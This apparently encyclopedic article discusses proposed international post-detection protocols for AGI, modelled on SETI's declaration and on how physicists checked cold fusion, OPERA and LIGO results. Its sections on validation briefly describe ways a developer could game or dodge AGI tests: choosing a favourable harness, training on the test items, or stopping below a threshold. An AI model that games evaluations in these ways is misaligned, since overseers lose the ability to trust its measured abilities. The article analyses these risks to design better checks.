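# International post-detection protocols for artificial general intelligence

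## What a post-detection protocol for AGI is and who proposed it

A post-detection protocol is a set of rules that people agree on in advance for checking, announcing and responding to a discovery. The term comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), whose scientists have had a written declaration since 1989 on what to do if they detect a signal. A post-detection protocol for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do the same for an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. A handful of writers have proposed one since 2023.

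A post-detection protocol for AGI addresses what happens after someone comes to believe, with some evidence, that an AI system is AGI. A company's engineers might finish training a model and struggle to name a desk job that it does worse than a person. An intelligence agency might conclude the same about a model at a foreign laboratory. A university researcher who rents access to a commercial model might come to believe it, as might an employee who has seen results that management would rather keep quiet. There are no settled rules for who checks the evidence, who hears about it and when, or what the system's owner has to do in the meantime.

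In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had already said that he personally thought "we're there", potentially with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no post-detection protocol required them to.

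The main argument for settling such things beforehand is that decisions made afterward would be rushed. The LessWrong post *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* argues that after an AI disaster that humanity survives, the public will demand action, and governments without a prepared answer may waste the opportunity or choose a harmful policy, such as limiting the use of AI models while their training continues at full speed. A claim of AGI would also set off demands for action within hours, even if no harm had occurred, while a serious check of the claim would probably take weeks.

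### The four parts of a protocol

A protocol of this kind needs a trigger, which is the event or measured value that activates it. It also needs validation, in which people other than the claimant check whether the evidence supports the claim. Disclosure rules cover what to tell regulators, other states and the public, and safety obligations set out what the developer, and perhaps governments, must do or stop doing once the protocol is activated.

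Suppose several governments and developers sign a protocol that is triggered when a model scores 90% on a set of tests the signatories keep secret (all the numbers here are invented). A developer's new model scores 93%. The developer must give a panel of outside scientists access to the model, and the panel has thirty days to repeat the tests and try others of its own choosing. If the panel confirms the result, the developer informs its own government the same day, that government informs the other signatories within 72 hours, and the panel publishes its finding a week later. The developer's safety obligations begin on the day of the first score. It must keep the model off the internet, guard the file that holds the model's trained parameters, and not start any larger training run.

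If the safety obligations began only when the panel confirmed the claim, the developer would gain by slowing the panel down. In this version they begin with the score, so the developer gains by never running the test. The drafters would therefore have to make testing compulsory or let somebody else do it. Whether a model reaches 90% can also depend on the software that connects it to the test. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with one version of that software and at 99.9% with another, so the choice between them would have decided whether the imaginary protocol took effect.

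### Two proposals that take SETI as the model

Scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, discussed how AI might revolutionise or destroy the world (Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*). The idea of copying SETI's arrangements for AI policy is much more recent, and it grew out of a mocking comparison. In the spring of 2023, a group of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank opposed to heavy regulation of technology, replied that by the same logic governments should prepare for an alien invasion (Omaar (2023), in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*). Astronomers think that intelligent aliens may exist, and Stephen Hawking warned that they might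 be conquerors, yet no country has stopped exploring space for that reason.

Her colleague Daniel Castro then took the comparison seriously, reasoning that if the two risks are alike, policymakers could treat AGI as scientists have treated aliens, by looking for it methodically and agreeing on what to do if they find it. In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, he called for a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute, named after the SETI Institute that American researchers founded in 1984. Its staff would build agreement on the signs of AGI, tests for it, its different levels and what researchers should do if they identify it. Companies and universities could voluntarily cooperate and submit their results. The institute would serve as a worldwide clearinghouse for evidence, and whistleblowers could report researchers who were hiding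 something.

Castro's article is undated, but its contents suggest late 2023. He discusses a plan for an intergovernmental panel on AI safety, which seems to be the one that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, published that autumn, and he says "nearly four decades" have passed since 1984. The earliest version with a firm date is Omaar's. On 6 December 2023, she proposed the SAGI Institute to a US Senate forum on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an affiliated think tank, and said that the model had "not yet been invoked" (Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*). She listed among the institute's tasks a "post-detection protocol" on how to give notice of AGI and to whom. She also distinguished the institute from the AI Safety Project that Lewis Ho of DeepMind and others had proposed, a laboratory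 that would do safety research with its own computing power and access to models. The SAGI Institute would only look for AGI and raise the alarm.

Castro said he made the proposal because he feared that policymakers, frightened by talk of doom, would "overreact" and stall useful innovation. He mentioned activists' call for a six-month pause in AI research. He rejected a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency because it would treat AI like nuclear weapons and lead to restrictions, and he thought it premature to manage the safety of AGI before anyone knew whether AGI was possible. He preferred a less restrictive institute that would monitor and report, which he hoped would satisfy both believers and sceptics. He also thought it could help the United States and China cooperate on recognising AGI while they competed on everything else, as American and Soviet scientists had cooperated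 on the search for aliens.

The second proposal comes from two AI researchers, Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik, in one of the three essays that make up Schneier, Sanders and colleagues' *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in April 2025. They thought that current methods of studying AGI were "not nearly rigorous enough". They wrote that companies such as OpenAI study its safety and social effects only as far as their leaders see fit, and that universities lack the money for a large effort of their own.

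Begoli and Sadovnik went through the SETI procedure step by step and applied it to AGI. SETI scientists first decided to look for narrowband radio signals, which they regard as the product of intelligent life alone. AGI researchers would likewise first have to define "general" and "intelligence", drawing on fields such as neuroscience, psychology, measurement science and philosophy. The second step is measurement. When SETI scientists find a candidate signal, an expert group applies established criteria, looks for repetition and has several facilities check it. For AI, Begoli and Sadovnik wanted a range of tests for problem-solving, rapid learning, reasoning and goal-directed behaviour. They warned that tests written for humans may mislead, since a machine can score very high on an IQ test and still fail at much simpler tasks. The final step is preparation, for which they proposed "internationally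 recognized AGI protocols" that would make the process transparent, apply good safety practice and open discussion of harder matters, such as what rights an AGI might have and how to contain it.

Castro used the analogy to argue for holding off regulation until there was something to regulate, while Begoli and Sadovnik used the same analogy to call for stricter science than the companies were supplying. Their proposals reflect this difference. Castro and Omaar say the most about disclosure, proposing a clearinghouse, provisions for whistleblowers and notice to the world, but they give the institute no right to inspect a model, so its scientists would judge only what developers chose to send. Begoli and Sadovnik concentrate on the trigger and on validation, and name no institution to do the work. None of them says much about safety obligations. Castro leaves "what researchers should do" for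 the institute to settle, and Begoli and Sadovnik offer little beyond "best practices".

### Which definition sets it off

A protocol that begins when someone builds AGI needs a definition of AGI, and experts have not agreed on one, as IBM notes in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Three definitions show the spread:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
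- Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, described it at an AI summit in 2026 as a system "that can exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can", in the words that The News International quotes in *New AGI benchmark*.
- Begoli and Sadovnik write of "systems that can perform any intellectual task a human can".

A hypothetical AI system drafts contracts, closes company accounts and maintains software for weeks without supervision, and does so better than the people firms now pay for this work. Its one odd gap is that it does not improve at a new board game over twenty rounds, whereas a ten-year-old would be winning by then.

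This system is probably AGI under OpenAI's definition, though it is unclear whether nursing and bricklaying count towards "most" valuable work. It is not AGI under Hassabis's definition, because it lacks the human cognitive ability to learn from a little experience. Begoli and Sadovnik's wording also excludes it if "any" is taken literally, but they ask whether an AGI must be able to do absolutely everything a human can, and leave the answer to the project they propose.

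If the system's makers closed the gap, it could learn the game and anything else a person could learn. But it might go wrong when working alone, so that an engineer had to approve every step. Begoli and Sadovnik would have to call this system AGI, and Hassabis probably would too. OpenAI's charter would exclude it because it is not highly autonomous. None of the three definitions is the strictest in every case, so a careful drafter cannot simply choose the most lenient one. It might be safer to start the protocol as soon as a system meets any of the three.

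AI systems normally have odd gaps in their abilities. The Federation of American Scientists, in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), calls the abilities of current AI "jagged", which makes it difficult to judge a system as a whole, and adds that performance in tests often fails to carry over to real conditions. Some researchers would drop the concept of AGI altogether. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to say which goals are worth pursuing and why. The paper is about research policy, but a drafter could apply its argument to a protocol by tying the trigger to specific, measurable abilities without mentioning AGI. The drawback is that a company's announcement of AGI would not in itself oblige anyone to use the protocol.

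### Where the comparison with SETI fails

Unlike a signal from another star, AGI will exist only if somebody builds it, which weakens Castro's argument for waiting. Astronomers cannot do anything about aliens until they find some, but an AI developer decides each month how large a model to train and what tools to give it. Obligations can therefore apply long before detection, and some of the useful ones may have lapsed by then. The developer can also influence whether AGI is detected, by training a system to do well on the agreed tests or by stopping just short of the threshold.

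Begoli and Sadovnik concede the second difference. They write that their analogy "can go only so far" because engineers will probably build AGI by degrees, so detection might take years or even decades, while contact with aliens could come suddenly. This concession is larger than they make it sound, because a protocol written for a single moment of discovery has no obvious starting point if each model is only somewhat more general than the last. A developer can always sincerely say that AGI is still one model away. Castro and Omaar both mention levels of AGI, though neither says what the levels would be. Levels would help because a protocol could then have several triggers, with light duties at the lower levels and heavy ones at the top.

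Ownership seems to be the hardest difference between SETI and AGI detection to overcome. When one observatory reports a signal, rivals can check it by pointing their own telescopes at the same patch of sky. An AI model runs on its developer's computers, so outsiders see only what the developer allows, and the developer has a financial stake in the answer. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, says that AI firms constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away and have made this central to their pitch to investors. An astronomer might gain some fame from a false alarm, but only until another observatory checks the signal. The incentive to exaggerate can also reverse. If a confirmed claim brings inspections and a halt to training, the same firm has reason to deny what it has built. Castro's whistleblowers would partly address concealment, but he has no answer to exaggeration, which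 was the more visible problem in September 2026.

### Whether anyone has adopted one

No state or international body is known to have adopted a post-detection protocol for AGI as of October 2026. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft provided for outside experts to verify a claim of AGI, but it bound only those two companies.

Governments have begun to discuss the question but have not answered it. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought policymakers together in the US Capitol to discuss topics including which warning signs might mark a shift towards more general and autonomous systems, as it reports in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). They were still looking for a trigger, in the sense used above. China has gone further in preparing for emergencies caused by AI. Its leadership has called for such preparation and has a response framework,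 although *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning as still under development. The framework might not cover the arrival of AGI, because a system could reach human level without causing an emergency.

Hassabis came closer to proposing a post-detection protocol in July 2026, when he called for an American standards body to which developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before launch, at first voluntarily (The Indian Express, in *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*). He argued for it on the grounds that AGI could arrive within a few years. The body would test for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deceptive behaviour, but he did not ask it to determine whether a model had reached human level.

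## The SETI declaration, 1989 to 2026

The SETI procedure that Castro, Omaar, Begoli and Sadovnik wanted to adapt for AI is a declaration a few pages long. It belongs to the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental organisation of space experts founded in 1960. The academy's SETI committee wrote the first version in 1989, shortened it in 2010 and replaced it in 2026.

False alarms were the original reason for the declaration. Radar and other human-made interference can mimic the signals that searchers look for, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting `E.T.' Fraud* warned in May 1989 that such events tempted attention-seekers and enthusiasts to announce aliens too early. According to the space magazine Supercluster, Allan Goodman of Georgetown University had already proposed a four-step code of conduct in 1985, which included diplomatic immunity for any visiting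 aliens.

### What a discoverer should do under the 2026 text

Suppose an astronomer surveying galaxies finds a very narrowband radio signal that seems to come from a single star. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), her suspicion that alien technology produced the signal is enough to start the procedure. The declaration sets no minimum strength or score. The evidence could also be a laser flash, waste heat from an enormous structure or an artefact in the solar system. Microbes and unexplained objects in the Earth's atmosphere do not count.

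The discoverer's first duty is to check the signal. She should use her own resources and bring in other investigators, ideally from several observatories and organisations with different instruments and methods. A fault in one receiver, or a transmitter near one telescope, would be unlikely to affect a telescope on another continent. The drafters warn that checking may take a long time and never give a definite answer.

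A researcher who detects a possible signal need not tell anyone about the checks on it until the discovery is confirmed. If rumours start, though, she or her institution may need to explain what they are doing, and they should label speculation as speculation. If they have already reported a candidate that turns out to be a satellite, they should promptly say so. She may refuse to deal with journalists, provided she does her best to see that her institution keeps the public informed. The institution should protect her safety and her career.

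A discovery counts as confirmed when the other investigators involved agree and the discoverers judge the degree of certainty credible. No outside body rules on the claim, so in practice the people the discoverers invited validate it. The discoverers or their institution should then promptly inform the public, the scientific community and the UN Secretary-General, and should have the opportunity to make the first announcement. A fuller, peer-reviewed report goes to bodies including the International Astronomical Union and the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. Peer review often takes months, and the declaration does not specify whether the announcement has to wait for it.

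Other scientists should get all the data, methods and code. The discoverers should keep tamper-proof records and store the data in at least two repositories in different parts of the world. For a radio signal, they should seek international agreement to protect its frequency from other transmissions.

The International Academy of Astronautics promises to maintain a Post-Detection Sub-Committee of scientists, lawyers, ethicists, social scientists and communications specialists, which would have only an advisory role after a confirmed discovery. The sub-committee did not yet exist on 5 June 2026, when the academy announced the new declaration and said that the SETI committee would "now move to establish" it (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026).

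### The missing procedure for a reply

Under the SETI declaration, nobody should reply to extraterrestrial intelligence until international consultations, held through the UN and similar bodies, have reached an outcome. The declaration leaves the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement. The first version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), did the same in nearly the same words.

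The committee tried to write that agreement. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed that any interested state could join consultations in the UN's outer space committee, and that the General Assembly would consider deciding whether to send a message. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, after the public had a chance to read it. The academy presented the draft to the UN committee in 2000, and it was still a draft in 2026.

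Hatfield and Trueblood (2020) point out in *SETI and Democracy* that nobody has defined "international consultation". They commissioned a poll of 2,000 British adults on how humanity should decide whether to respond to a signal. Only 11% wanted a randomly selected citizens' assembly to determine the response. In a worldwide referendum, 56% would vote to make contact and 13% against. Michael Garrett, the astrophysicist who chairs the SETI committee, is "pretty sure" that his committee would advise against replying, so the experts and the public may well disagree.

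### What changed between the versions

The 2010 version is available as the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*. The three texts differ most on these points:

| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Parties to the declaration | Signatories | The whole SETI community, without signatures |
| While checks continue | Tell the other parties and national authorities, but not the public | No duty to disclose, and no premature disclosure | No duty to disclose, but comment if rumours make it necessary |
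| A candidate that fails the checks | The discoverer may publish it like any unknown phenomenon | No specific rule | Correct any earlier report promptly |
| First announcement | The discoverer's "privilege" | No rule | The discoverer's "opportunity" |
| Reply to a signal | None before international consultations | None without the guidance and consent of a body such as the UN | None before the outcome of international consultations |

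The internet was one reason for the 2010 revision. The SETI League (2010), a membership group and the first organisation to endorse the new text, said that the internet had changed how scientists collaborate. By 2026 the committee had further concerns. Garrett cited deepfakes and automated misinformation, which could turn an unverified claim into confusion or panic. The academy also wanted to protect researchers from harassment and from having their private details published. The wider definition of evidence reflects searches that now go well beyond radio.

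The reply clause caused the most trouble. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drafters first proposed stronger wording than the 2010 text's, then offered a softer alternative. The final text no longer requires anyone's consent to a reply. If the consultations ended in deadlock, an astronomer with a transmitter could argue that deadlock was their outcome and that she was free to reply.

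According to *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026), the SETI committee approved the text in a vote held in December 2025 and January 2026. It is dated 1 June 2026, and Denning, Garrett and colleagues (2026) were due to present it at the International Astronautical Congress in Turkey on 6 October.

### Scales for doubtful detections

Most candidates will be neither clearly alien nor clearly false, and "we are still checking" does not tell the public much. Astronomers designed the Rio Scale for this problem. It runs up to 10 and multiplies a claim's credibility by the level of its consequences, as *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) defines it. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, revised it, and the new score is

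R = Q × δ

where Q rates the consequences if the claim is true and δ is the probability that the signal really comes from extraterrestrial intelligence.

Suppose astronomers receive what may be a message from a nearby star. They give it a Q of 8 and think it has an even chance of being real, so R is 4. They are also certain they have found the ruins of a long-dead civilisation thousands of light years away, with a Q of 4 and a δ of 1, so R is also 4. (These numbers are invented.) A government would want to treat the two cases very differently, but the score doesn't show why. Critics have also called the scale subjective, and Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2019) published a rebuttal.

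The 2010 declaration recommended the Rio Scale "or its equivalent" for explaining candidates to the public, while the 2026 version recommends only "best practices and tools in science communication".

In 2021, NASA scientists proposed a different design, the seven-step Confidence of Life Detection scale, for assessing evidence of any kind of life, including microbes. Researchers start with a possible sign of life, rule out contamination, show that living things could produce the sign in that environment and then rule out the known non-biological explanations. The upper steps require independent evidence and follow-up observations. A claim's position on the scale depends on which checks scientists have completed, not on how much the discovery would matter.

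### The test case: BLC1

On 29 April 2019, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded a narrow signal near 982 MHz while pointed at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The telescope was observing for Breakthrough Listen, a SETI project with $100 million of private funding over ten years. A student intern found the signal in the stored data in late 2020, and the project named it Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1, or BLC1.

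The Guardian reported the BLC1 signal on 18 December 2020, while the team was still checking it. In October 2021 the team published its finding that BLC1 was interference from human electronics. Several ordinary radio emissions had mixed to produce a false signal at a new frequency, which happened to appear when the telescope pointed at Proxima Centauri and disappear when it turned away. The researchers also found dozens of similar signals at related frequencies, which an extraterrestrial sender would have no reason to transmit.

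*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (2021) scored BLC1 on the Rio 2.0 scale. It gave the signal 6 for how well others could study and re-observe it, 8 for confidence that the instrument had not caused it, and 1 for how likely it was to be alien technology. The resulting δ was 0.00001. Even with the highest possible Q of 10, R would be 0.0001, which the paper reported as 0. The paper criticized the scale for giving little information about such signals, because it does not distinguish well between scores from 0 to 1. Most real candidates will probably fall in that range.

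The 2010 declaration applied at the time, and the team followed its verification rule. They looked hard for an ordinary explanation, made no claim of aliens and published the negative result, which the rules did not specifically require. But news of BLC1 leaked within months of its discovery, despite the rule against premature disclosure. Garrett told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that even small groups find such secrets difficult to keep, and that the first detection of gravitational waves also leaked. The signal never came back, so a second observatory could not settle what it was, and the project that had found it did the checking.

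The public had about ten months to speculate between the leak and the finding. The 2026 text handles this situation better because it drops the ban on premature disclosure and allows comment to dispel rumours. BLC1 did not test the later steps, and nobody has yet had to notify the Secretary-General or refrain from replying.

### Criticisms and replies

John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, called the declaration "wholly inadequate" in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016). No government recognises it as law. Chinese SETI scientists had not pledged to follow it, although China had just built the world's largest single-dish radio telescope. An intern who had never heard of the rules could post a detection on Twitter. The drafters had not consulted defence ministries, security services or world leaders, who might not share the drafters' belief in complete openness.

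Gertz's remedies were much stricter than the declaration. He wanted a standing committee that would report to the UN Security Council and include experts in intelligence, diplomacy and emergency planning. The public would learn of a detection but not the signal's position in the sky, which someone could use to aim a transmitter, and national laws would punish leaks. He argued that the search is science, but that what people do after a detection, apart from confirming it, is public policy. He conceded that secrecy would be difficult because the observatories confirming a signal need its position.

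The academy is a private body, so it can do little about the declaration's lack of legal force. It instead presents the declaration as good practice for the whole community, which is also why the 2026 version has no signatories. This avoids an awkward list without China on it, but readers can no longer tell who has promised to follow the declaration. The academy has answered the complaint that the rules are too general by saying it will add practical guidelines and a code of conduct. The SETI Post-Detection Hub at the University of St Andrews would go further. *SETI Post-Detection Futures* (2025), by Genevieve, Kovacevic and colleagues, asks NASA to pay for trained teams, scenario exercises and an international response network.

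Leaks and discoveries by outsiders are harder to address. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010) quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who led the academy's earlier post-detection group, as admitting that nothing stops an astronomer from going straight to the press or a government. Davies took comfort from the likelihood that a SETI researcher would make the discovery and follow the rules. But Garrett now thinks the discoverer will "more than likely" be someone looking for something else, who may not know the rules exist.

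Garrett largely accepts the complaint that scientists wrote rules for everyone. He told Cooper that scientists are no better placed than anyone else to decide what should follow a discovery. He drafted the 2026 text with an anthropologist, a lawyer and a specialist in science communication. But the consultation was narrow. The academy says the update "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners, but Garrett and colleagues report that they invited more than 350 people to comment and received 30 responses on the text. Most of the mailing lists were for people already involved in SETI.

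### What would carry over to an AGI claim

Checks by several organisations using different methods would carry over well to AGI. Astronomers switch telescopes to find out whether the instrument caused the signal, and AI testers could change the tests and the surrounding software for the same reason. The duties to correct failed claims and to label unconfirmed statements would also be useful, and the second would have applied to Huang's "AGI has arrived". A ladder of completed checks would probably suit AGI better than a single score, because it would show readers when only the company that made a model had tested it.

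The SETI rule for confirmation would not work for AGI. It lets discoverers choose their fellow investigators and judge the certainty themselves, so an AI company could appoint friendly testers and confirm its own claim. Its rivals could not check the result for themselves the way astronomers can. An AGI protocol would need validators who have a right of access to the model and whom the developer does not choose.

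Keeping a discovery secret while it is verified is also much riskier with AI. A radio signal that left its star centuries ago will not become more dangerous while astronomers argue about it, but a company can spend those months using its model to develop the next one. The 1989 rule that discoverers should inform national authorities, which the International Academy of Astronautics later dropped, would therefore be worth reviving for AGI. The rule would also be easier to apply to AGI, because anyone with access to telescope data might find a signal, but few companies can train the most capable models, so governments know which ones to regulate.

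Complete openness about data would be a mistake if it included the model's trained parameters, since anyone with enough computers could then run the system. Gertz's division would fit better, with the finding announced and the test results published, but anything that would let others act on it withheld. Protections for researchers would also need to change, because the SETI declaration relies on institutions to protect their staff, and someone at an AI lab who reports a hidden AGI may need protection from the lab.

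The closest equivalent of SETI's rule against replying to a signal before international consultations would be a rule against releasing the system, or training a larger one, before such consultations. Astronomers lose little by staying silent, but a developer that waits loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. It would therefore have strong reasons to reject the rule, which it could ignore without penalty. The consultations would also need a procedure and a deadline, which SETI has managed without since 1989 because nobody has detected extraterrestrial intelligence.

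## How scientists have checked extraordinary claims

Astronomers have so far applied the SETI rules only to false alarms such as BLC1. Physicists have more experience with startling results, including two famous ones that were wrong and one that was right.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. The news appeared first in the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal, and the University of Utah held a press conference the same day, according to Physics Today.

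Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment with few details of how it was done. Some announced that they had confirmed it but quickly had to retract, according to Physics World. Fusion should also release neutrons, which produce gamma rays when water absorbs them, and Pons and Fleischmann had offered gamma-ray measurements as proof. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found serious flaws in these measurements. The pair had used them to calculate a rate of neutron production that was 40 times too high, according to the American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989). By that autumn, a federal panel had rejected the claim.

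Supporters of cold fusion blamed the failed replications on poor palladium or technique, and some never gave up. In 2004 the US Department of Energy had 18 reviewers look at the newer evidence. Scientific American reported that they split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess power was compelling, but the department found the case no more convincing than it had been 15 years earlier.

### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

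In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos sent 730 km through the Earth's crust, from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under a mountain in Italy, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light would need about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, so the neutrinos seemed to exceed the speed of light by 7.4 km per second, according to *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity"* (2011). Physicists believe that nothing can travel faster than light. After spending months looking for a mistake, the team published its method and asked others to find one, without claiming to have overturned relativity.

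Outsiders soon raised possible errors, including a statistical one described in *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011). CERN had sent its particles in long pulses, so nobody knew when any single neutrino had left, and the team had to infer the travel time from thousands of arrivals. CERN then removed this problem by sending much shorter pulses, and the neutrinos still arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

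The new pulses made no difference because the team was still using the same clock. Early in 2012 the team found that a badly connected fibre-optic cable was delaying the time signal to the detector, and that a second fault in the clock had partly hidden the effect. A neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, which did not depend on the faulty connection, measured neutrinos from the same beam and found no sign that they travelled faster than light. The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) gives an arrival time compatible with the speed of light. The team repeated the measurement in 2012 with data collected for that purpose.

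OPERA's original result had a significance of about six standard deviations, which would normally make chance a very unlikely explanation. The cause was a loose cable rather than chance, and the significance calculation did not account for the cable because nobody suspected it.

### LIGO's false signal and its real one

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors about 3,000 km apart, in Louisiana and Washington State. They are built to detect gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that colliding stars and black holes produce. Ground tremors and equipment faults can look like signals, so the team tested its ability to tell them apart.

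In September 2010 a few insiders moved the mirrors at LIGO and at Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, to imitate a passing gravitational wave. The analysts knew that someone might plant a signal but not whether or when it had happened. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) describes how they learned that the signal was fake only after they had finished analysing it. They had nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. The exercise took an extreme amount of time and effort, according to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), and some puzzling features of the signal came from slightly outdated software that the insiders had used to create it.

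An earlier planted signal had tested whether the team would miss a real one. An automatic warning about seismic noise in Louisiana ruled out the planted signal, though *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) says the team would probably have pursued it anyway.

On 14 September 2015 both detectors recorded a real signal from two merging black holes. One search compared the data with the wave shapes that theory predicts for such mergers. *GW150914* (2016) estimates that noise would produce a match this strong less than once in 203,000 years.

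A second search assumed much less about the shape of the signal. To estimate how often noise alone could produce such a strong candidate, analysts shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that anything appearing in both at once had to be noise. By repeating this with many different shifts, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 67,400 years. They had sorted candidates into three classes, and no noise event in the signal's class was as strong as the signal. Dividing the 67,400 years by three to account for the classes gave a false alarm rate below one in 22,500 years. When they merged two of the classes, four noise events were stronger than the signal, and the rate rose to one in 8,400 years. The rate therefore depended partly on how the analysts grouped the data, and *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) reports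 both results.

LIGO announced its discovery of gravitational waves with a peer-reviewed paper on 11 February 2016, five months after the signal arrived. It also released the data so outsiders could analyze it themselves.

### Applying the same practices to AI

A panel could run a blind test by writing new problems, keeping the answers secret and giving the model each problem once. Mathematicians did something close to this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such answers are hard to verify without expert review.

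The problems have to be new because the model's training data may contain old ones along with their answers, and outsiders cannot search that data. An old answer is also easy to mistake for a new one. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had only found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. New problems don't stay new for long either, because if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives every question and could train the next model on it.

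A protocol could also test the validators, much as the Big Dog, a fake signal secretly added to detector data, tested gravitational-wave researchers. Someone could occasionally give the validators an older model under the new one's name and see whether they still confirmed the claim.

**Independent instruments.** Several laboratories could each use their own tests, but they would normally all reach the model through the developer's servers. OPERA's short-pulse test had a similar problem, because the new method shared a faulty part with the old one. If the developer gave testers a special version of the model, every laboratory would get the same misleading result. Validators would therefore need to run a copy on computers they control. They would also need to vary the harness, the software around the model.

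LIGO published an estimate of how often something other than a gravitational wave would look like one. The equivalent for AI is how often a system that is not AGI would pass the tests. A benchmark score's margin of error is easy to calculate, but it does not measure this. A panel could try the tests on older models that everyone agrees fall short, but these models are too few and too similar to support a figure like LIGO's. The estimate would also leave out any fault that nobody had thought of.

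For an AI system, the published methods would include the prompts, the harness, the number of attempts and the failures. Without these details, a developer could blame every failed replication on the testers' prompts, as supporters of cold fusion blamed the palladium. Chemists who doubted Pons and Fleischmann could build their own cells, but few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and developers keep their training methods secret. In practice, replication would therefore mean testing the same model again.

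Developers update and withdraw models, so a check as long as LIGO's might outlast the version that prompted it. A protocol could require the developer to keep an unaltered copy until the panel finishes. The panel would have to run each test several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. LIGO's long silence and the secrecy that the SETI rules allow would both be too risky for AI.

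### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Outsiders can check some of an AI system's output without access to the system. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not released. The company supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

To use Lean, a mathematician or a model writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code. The Lean software then checks that every step follows logically from what came before. Anyone can download the file and run the check on an ordinary computer. They should also look for the keyword "sorry", which marks a missing step, and for extra assumptions the author has added. They do not need to trust OpenAI, have access to the model or know how it found the proof.

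OpenAI had formalised about 42% of the main results, according to its repository, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure on 29 November. The share is lower when counted by problem, with Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

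OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found them in an internal audit.

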